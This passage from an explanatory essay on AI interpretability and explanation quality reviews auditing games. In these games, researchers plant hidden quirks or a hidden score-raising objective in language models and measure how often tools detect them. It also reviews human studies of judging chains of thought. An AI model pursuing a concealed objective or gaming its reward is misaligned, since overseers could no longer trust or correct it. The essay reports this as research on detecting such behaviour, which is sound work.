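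Szablewski and colleagues tested more directly how a quirk's origin affects its detection. They planted the same quirks in different ways, adjusting the training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator using an activation oracle then tried to identify the quirk from unrelated prompts. The investigator was right 41.1 percent of the time for models trained directly on the quirk, but only 16.3 percent for models that had learned it by imitating another model's responses. Accuracy fell to 10.8 percent when the researchers worked the quirk into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. Models that behave alike can therefore differ greatly in how easily a tool exposes the behaviour, though all of these models had only about a billion parameters and the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

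Most of the better results also came from comparing a model with its original version. Many commercial models have no obvious original to compare with.

Planted behaviours may not always be easier to find, because planting one can damage the model, as Wang and colleagues point out. In one published set of models, trained to apply a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car, the quality of ordinary conversation fell to 85.7 percent of the original model's score. One of these models gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, because it had learned to answer only yes or no. Across 19 models from Szablewski's team, a simple tool that translates activations into likely words revealed the quirk more readily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that careless training can hide a behaviour from some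 tools while exposing it to others.

The results of an auditing game are therefore best read as specific to the way its behaviours were planted. Nobody yet knows which way of planting behaviours produces ones most like the flaws that arise by themselves.

### From explained cases to the model

Auditors often explain a number of individual outputs and then describe the model. The reasoning goes:

1. In a certain share of the cases examined, factor f made the difference to the output.
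2. The cases examined are typical of inputs of kind K.
3. Therefore f makes the difference in about the same share of all inputs of kind K.

A conclusion about the model drawn from individual explanations can be wrong even if every explanation is right. In the invented hiring example, a career break made the difference for 6 of the 440 rejected applicants. Suppose those six and six others complain, and an investigator correctly explains all twelve rejections. The investigator would attribute half of them to career breaks, although the share among all 440 rejections is 1.4 percent.

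Research methods can select cases in a similar way. CHIVE investigates outputs that another model has flagged as surprising. Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts may well involve simpler processes than the rest.

A random sample avoids this problem but can still miss some reasons for rejection. If the investigator explains 30 randomly chosen rejections and finds that none were due to a career break, career breaks could still account for about 40 of the 440 rejections.

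The investigator also has to choose the right K. Career breaks explain 1.4 percent of rejections and affect 0.6 percent of all applications. But of the 20 applicants who mentioned a break, 6, or 30 percent, lost an "advance" because of it. All three figures are correct, but a regulator worried about people with career breaks needs the last one, and either of the others would badly mislead them.

### From the model to one output

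The opposite inference starts from a true description of the model:

1. On inputs of kind K, factor f makes output y much more common.
2. This input is of kind K, and the output was y.
3. Therefore the output was y because of f.

The description does provide some evidence about the case. Let r₁ be the rate of rejection when applicants have little experience, and r₀ the rate when investigators edit the same applications to show more. Among the applicants rejected in the first condition, the share for whom experience made the difference is at least

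(r₁ − r₀) / r₁.

In the example this is (0.95 − 0.10) / 0.95, or 89 percent. The true share could be higher in other cases, because showing more experience might also cause some new rejections, which would partly offset the ones it reversed. So a reviewer who knows only that an applicant had little experience and was rejected can conclude that experience probably made the difference.

Applying the general figures to Orr is still a guess, and the guess is wrong. The reviewer can't use those figures to distinguish Orr from the 340 applicants for whom more experience would have reversed the rejection. Without the edited applications, the reviewer couldn't reliably calculate the 89 percent, since applicants with little experience may also be weaker in other ways.

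It is easy to make the same mistake with a model whose hidden objective is known. The version of Claude in the auditing game adds chocolate to recipes because it predicts that this will raise its score. But when a user asks it for brownies, the request is enough to explain the chocolate.

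## How well human reviewers judge explanations

Language models did most of the judging in the experiments on step importance and on predicting a model's other answers. But the letter to Hale was written for a person, and people may read explanations differently than language models do. Several studies have given people an explanation and a question with a known answer, then counted how often they answered correctly.

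### Telling which sentence led to which

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people how the sentences in a chain of thought depended on each other. The chains came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 school arithmetic problems without a mistake. Each of the 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target. As a hint, they saw the start of the replacement.

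To find the right answers, the researchers deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the next sentence again at temperature zero. A language model then rated the new sentence's similarity to the original on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change. In each question, exactly one of the four options caused a change.

Participants chose the right option 29 percent of the time, and guessing would have given 25 percent. The best participant scored 48 percent and the worst 12 percent. Background made no detectable difference. People with a science or technical education averaged 28 percent and the others 30 percent, and those already familiar with reasoning text did no better than the rest. Participants spent about 52 seconds on a typical question, but spending longer didn't help.

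Pooling their answers helped somewhat. The most popular option was right on 40 percent of the questions, or 20 of 50, which guessing would achieve only about once in 70 tries. So the group had picked up something real. But agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. On 25 questions at least half the participants chose the same option, and they were right on only 10 of them. (The paper's abstract gives 42 percent for these questions, which isn't a possible score out of 25.)

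One question concerned James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Many readers would probably choose option B, an earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres. The right answer was C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without C, the model started to write about what it should find first.

This example also illustrates the main objection to the study. The model could still read the length of a sprint in the problem, so deleting B changed nothing. As with the two museum sentences, the model may have used B when it wrote the target, and the answer key would still list B as having no influence.

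Running the test at temperature zero limits it further, because the output doesn't show the probabilities. A filler phrase can count as crucial if deleting it changes which of two almost equally likely sentences the model prints. A deletion that makes the target sentence much less likely doesn't count if the model still prints the same words. The test also covers only the next sentence, but a model that writes about its goal first may still give the length of the sprint soon after and reach the same total.

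These objections limit what the 29 percent means, but they don't invalidate it. The instructions specified exactly which kind of influence to look for, and the hint gave participants part of the outcome. A low score is therefore fair evidence that people can't tell from reading the text what effect deleting a sentence would have. It is much weaker evidence that they misunderstood the argument or couldn't tell which facts the final answer needed. Levy and colleagues go further, describing reasoning models as a new kind of language user with rules very different from ours. That may be true, but a test that treats a repeated fact as irrelevant would produce some of the same mismatch even if a human had written the text.

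Accuracy depended more on which model wrote the chain than on who read it. Participants scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 20.9 percent on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that something in those questions drew people towards wrong options. However, all 80 participants answered the same questions, only about 25 for each model, so the difference may partly reflect which questions the researchers selected.

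### Predicting the next answer

Even if readers can't trace a chain of thought, it might help them predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict the outputs of older models. People made predictions before and after seeing explanations. The researchers compared five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

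Hong and Roth used the same before-and-after design with a language model in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They guessed again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

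People became much more confident and got about 14 more predictions right out of 700. With so few participants, a gain of that size could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice, since no group made a second guess without an explanation.

The gain varied with the kind of follow-up question:

| How the follow-up differed from the first question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
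|---|---|---|
| Added supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed an assumption behind the question | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers only 100 questions, so no single difference means much. The low scores in the third row are more interesting, because random guessing would get 50 percent. Participants' notes show that many expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer. That works well when the follow-up is nearly the same question, but badly when its premise has changed.

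The notes also suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion the model applies again in the follow-up. In one case, GPT-4 had explained that school lunch programmes in the United States give free or cheaper meals to eligible students. A participant used eligibility as the criterion and reasoned that few students are guaranteed a lunch. GPT-4 applied the same criterion when it answered the follow-up.

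Other explanations didn't help because they didn't cover what had changed. For example, GPT-4 had answered that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed one of the conditions, and the participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still answer yes.

Sometimes an explanation led a participant to replace a good guess with a bad one. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Hale's letter could mislead in the same way, since a reader who learns that other candidates had more experience could easily treat that as a rule for judging the next applicant.

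### Finding a mistake in the text

People do much better when the error they are looking for is in the text itself. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems and present its work in six formats. They then put one mistake into some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for the faulty step.

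| Format | Found the faulty step | Saw a mistake in a correct solution | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

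The format that people liked best was among the worst for finding mistakes. Lim and colleagues also stress that two of the favourite formats had the highest rates of false alarm. This evidence is weak because each participant judged each format once in this task, and only some of those solutions contained a mistake, so 7.7 and 20.8 percent probably represent about 2 of 26 people and 5 of 24. The differences in finding the faulty step are too large to dismiss as easily, although the comparison isn't perfectly even, because only two of the formats contained mistakes in the factual problems.

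A reader can find a wrong calculation by redoing it, without knowing anything about the model, which is the kind of checking Fok and Weld had in mind with their maze. Deciding which sentence the model relied on requires information that the text doesn't contain. This difference may explain why the score was 95.5 percent here but 29 percent in the sentence-deletion test.

Lim and colleagues asked the same participants which step led most directly to the answer, and the participants disagreed widely. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An explicit plan helped people notice where the reasoning changed direction, but did not help them agree on which step mattered.

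### Catching wrong answers

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the reader that there is a mistake to find, and the explanation usually supports the answer. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) showed each of 136 people four right and four wrong answers to questions about short passages, without telling them the proportion. Some participants also saw highlighted words, chosen by a person or by an attribution method such as integrated gradients. Others saw a written explanation from a person or ChatGPT, and the control groups saw a quotation or nothing extra.

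Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers and 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48 percent), although they could read the passage. No kind of explanation made a statistically significant difference. People judged 81 percent of answers correctly with highlighting from integrated gradients, compared with 79 percent without highlighting. With ChatGPT's explanations, they judged 67.5 percent correctly, compared with 72.5 percent for the same questions without any explanation.

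People who trusted the system more did worse, with a correlation of −0.38 between trust and accuracy. This is partly due to the study's design, because anyone who accepted everything would score exactly 50 percent. The same trust would lead to higher accuracy with a system that is usually right. Pafla and colleagues also suspect that people judge highlighting by whether it marks the words they would have marked themselves, a habit the researchers noticed in their own reactions while preparing the study.

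Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that their participants mostly couldn't solve, unlike questions about a passage, where readers can look up the answer. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants were paid a bonus for each correct judgement.

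| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Justification written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

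In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full chain of thought made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, so it helped them tell right from wrong as well as arguments on both sides did. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought and justifications are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong.

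The group that saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 7.3 points below the group that saw only the answer. With about 100 wrong answers judged in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points. The 3.8-point rise with justifications is even smaller. Establishing either effect would take a much larger experiment.

Other work gives better reason to worry about justifications. According to Palod and colleagues, an experiment by Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had found, with earlier AI systems, that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. This effect does little harm when a system is nearly always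 right, since most of the extra acceptances are correct, but it is harmful when a few errors matter a great deal.

People were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. Participants in the exam study said that 83 percent of the justifications helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent of the full chains of thought. But another model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the justifications without access to how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes similar findings from earlier studies, in which users often relied on how plausible the reasoning sounded instead of whether it was correct.

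Participants' feeling that they had understood was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found a full chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged it correctly 56 percent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36 percent of the time and judged it correctly 67 percent of the time. An awkward or confusing chain may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers with unhelpful chains were wrong.

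### Comparing case-level and model-level explanations

Two studies directly tested whether people make better decisions with an explanation of one output or an explanation of the whole model, though in both studies the programs being explained were simpler than language models.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments with 242 participants in total. In one, people decided on loan applications with advice from a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. In the other, they screened job applicants with advice from a similar program. Both programs worked from tables of facts such as income or years of experience. Some participants saw how much each fact had affected the advice on the current applicant, and others saw what the researchers call a model-centric explanation. In the hiring experiment, this summarised the program's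 general behaviour. In the loan experiment, it was an anchor rule, which has features of both kinds of explanation, so that comparison is less clear.

When the program's advice was right, people decided correctly more often with the case-level explanation than with the model-centric one. The estimates from the fitted model are about 59 versus 49 percent correct when the program reported low confidence, and 81 versus 73 percent when it reported high confidence. The program's stated confidence therefore made more difference than the type of explanation. However, deciding correctly on these trials just meant following the advice, so people may have done better because they judged the advice better or because they were more willing to follow it.

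Wrong advice is the better test, but the evidence on it is thin. Cau and Spano looked at 133 decisions in which the program gave wrong advice with low confidence. Case-level explanations seemed to reduce how often people who don't particularly enjoy hard thinking copied the wrong advice, from 28 to 11 percent, but increase it from 17 to 24 percent among people who do. The researchers suggest that careful thinkers may have talked themselves into the program's reasons. The reversal only just reached statistical significance, and the paper's regression table implies far higher rates of copying in the hiring task, between 62 and 81 percent, so at most the direction of the effect is worth testing again.

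Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, used film reviews and a linear classifier. Their 42 participants decided whether reviews were positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation of the classifier's verdict to help them. The explanations were:

- words that mattered in this review, from LIME;
- words that matter in general, from a logistic regression;
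- general rules, from a decision tree;
- a rule covering this review and similar ones, from the anchors method.

People preferred the general explanations. They gave the logistic regression 3.04 out of 5 for satisfaction and the decision tree 2.96, compared with 2.62 for anchors and 2.55 for LIME. When asked which explanation they trusted most, 27 of 39 people chose the logistic regression, 9 chose the decision tree, and 3 chose anchors or LIME. Some who chose the decision tree said its words were related to films or that it sounded like a review.

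Cesarini and colleagues nevertheless rate the narrower explanations as more useful, because people classified reviews faster with them, and fastest with anchors. Speed is a questionable measure of usefulness here, because a reader who just copies the hint will also be quick, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone had understood the classifier.

People's trust also had little to do with checking. They favoured words that fit their idea of a film review, so they were judging plausibility. Their trust happened to be well placed for this classifier, because the logistic regression agreed with it on 99 percent of reviews. No short list of words could describe a language model that closely. People could place the same trust in an employer's general statement about the criteria its model uses to assess applicants because it sounds sensible, even if it is far less accurate.

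### Using models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and small, so researchers often use a language model in place of human readers. This works well for some narrow tasks. For example, Levy and colleagues checked 200 of their model's ratings of whether two sentences meant the same thing, and agreed with all of them.

Predicting how a person will respond to an explanation is harder. Hong and Roth gave a model the same task as their volunteers. Its answers matched theirs 60.1 percent of the time before the explanation and 59.1 percent after it, compared with about 50 percent expected from random guessing.

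That figure is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it may seem. Before seeing an explanation, the volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer correctly in 61.4 percent of cases. On yes-or-no questions, a perfect predictor of GPT-4's answers would have matched the volunteers' predictions 61.4 percent of the time. An agreement of 60 percent could therefore come from an excellent predictor or from a mediocre one that shares some of people's mistakes. Either way, the model's guess about a particular question is a poor substitute for a person's. Judging how poor would also require knowing how often two people agree. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 matched people about as well as they matched each other, but neither match was very close.

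Explanations helped model judges far more than they helped human volunteers. On average, they raised a weaker model's accuracy by 30 to 32 points and a stronger model's by 15 to 16. The volunteers' accuracy rose by 2 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the model judges read explanations from three models and the volunteers read only GPT-4's, on a smaller set of questions. The model judges also had to decide whether an answer could be inferred at all, so some of their gain may come from judging fewer answers impossible to infer. Still, a company that tested its explanations only on model readers could greatly overestimate how much they help people.

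Model readers are more useful for finding out whether an explanation contains the information needed for a prediction. If a strong model can't predict anything from it, a person probably can't either. But even when a model can, a person may miss the relevant sentence or seize on a vivid detail such as the danger of police work. A model that predicts well is also a poor test of which explanations fool people, because the same explanations may not fool the model.

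### When reviewers can run tests

In all of these experiments, people could only read and could not run the model. A reviewer with access to the model could answer any question in the sentence-deletion test by removing each of the four options and having the model write the next sentence again. With the same settings, this would give a perfect score, because the researchers made the answer key the same way. Likewise, someone who can ask GPT-4 a follow-up question doesn't need to predict its answer.

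So the low scores measure what people can learn by reading alone, and access to the model would remove much of the difficulty. Some would remain, because deleting one sentence at a time still misses facts that are stated twice, such as the 60 metres. Even single deletions take 4,851 reruns in a chain of 100 sentences if the reviewer tests each sentence against every later one except the next.

Rerunning a model also doesn't show whether its answer is right. The participants who judged exam answers needed a way to work out the physics, and running DeepSeek-R1 again would mostly have shown them whether it gave the same answer. The best way to check an answer about a passage is to read the passage.

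An explanation may influence which tests a reviewer chooses to run. Someone who receives Hale's letter would naturally start by changing Hale's experience. The result would cast doubt on the letter but wouldn't point to the career break. If an explanation names a real but minor factor, a reviewer might see a small effect and stop testing.

This work has largely not measured how well people choose and interpret such tests. Lim and colleagues did not study even follow-up questions to the model, which they left for future research. The closest evidence is the 2025 auditing game, in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Those teams investigated a model over an extended exercise, had far more to work with than a rejected applicant has, and knew from the start that there was something to find.
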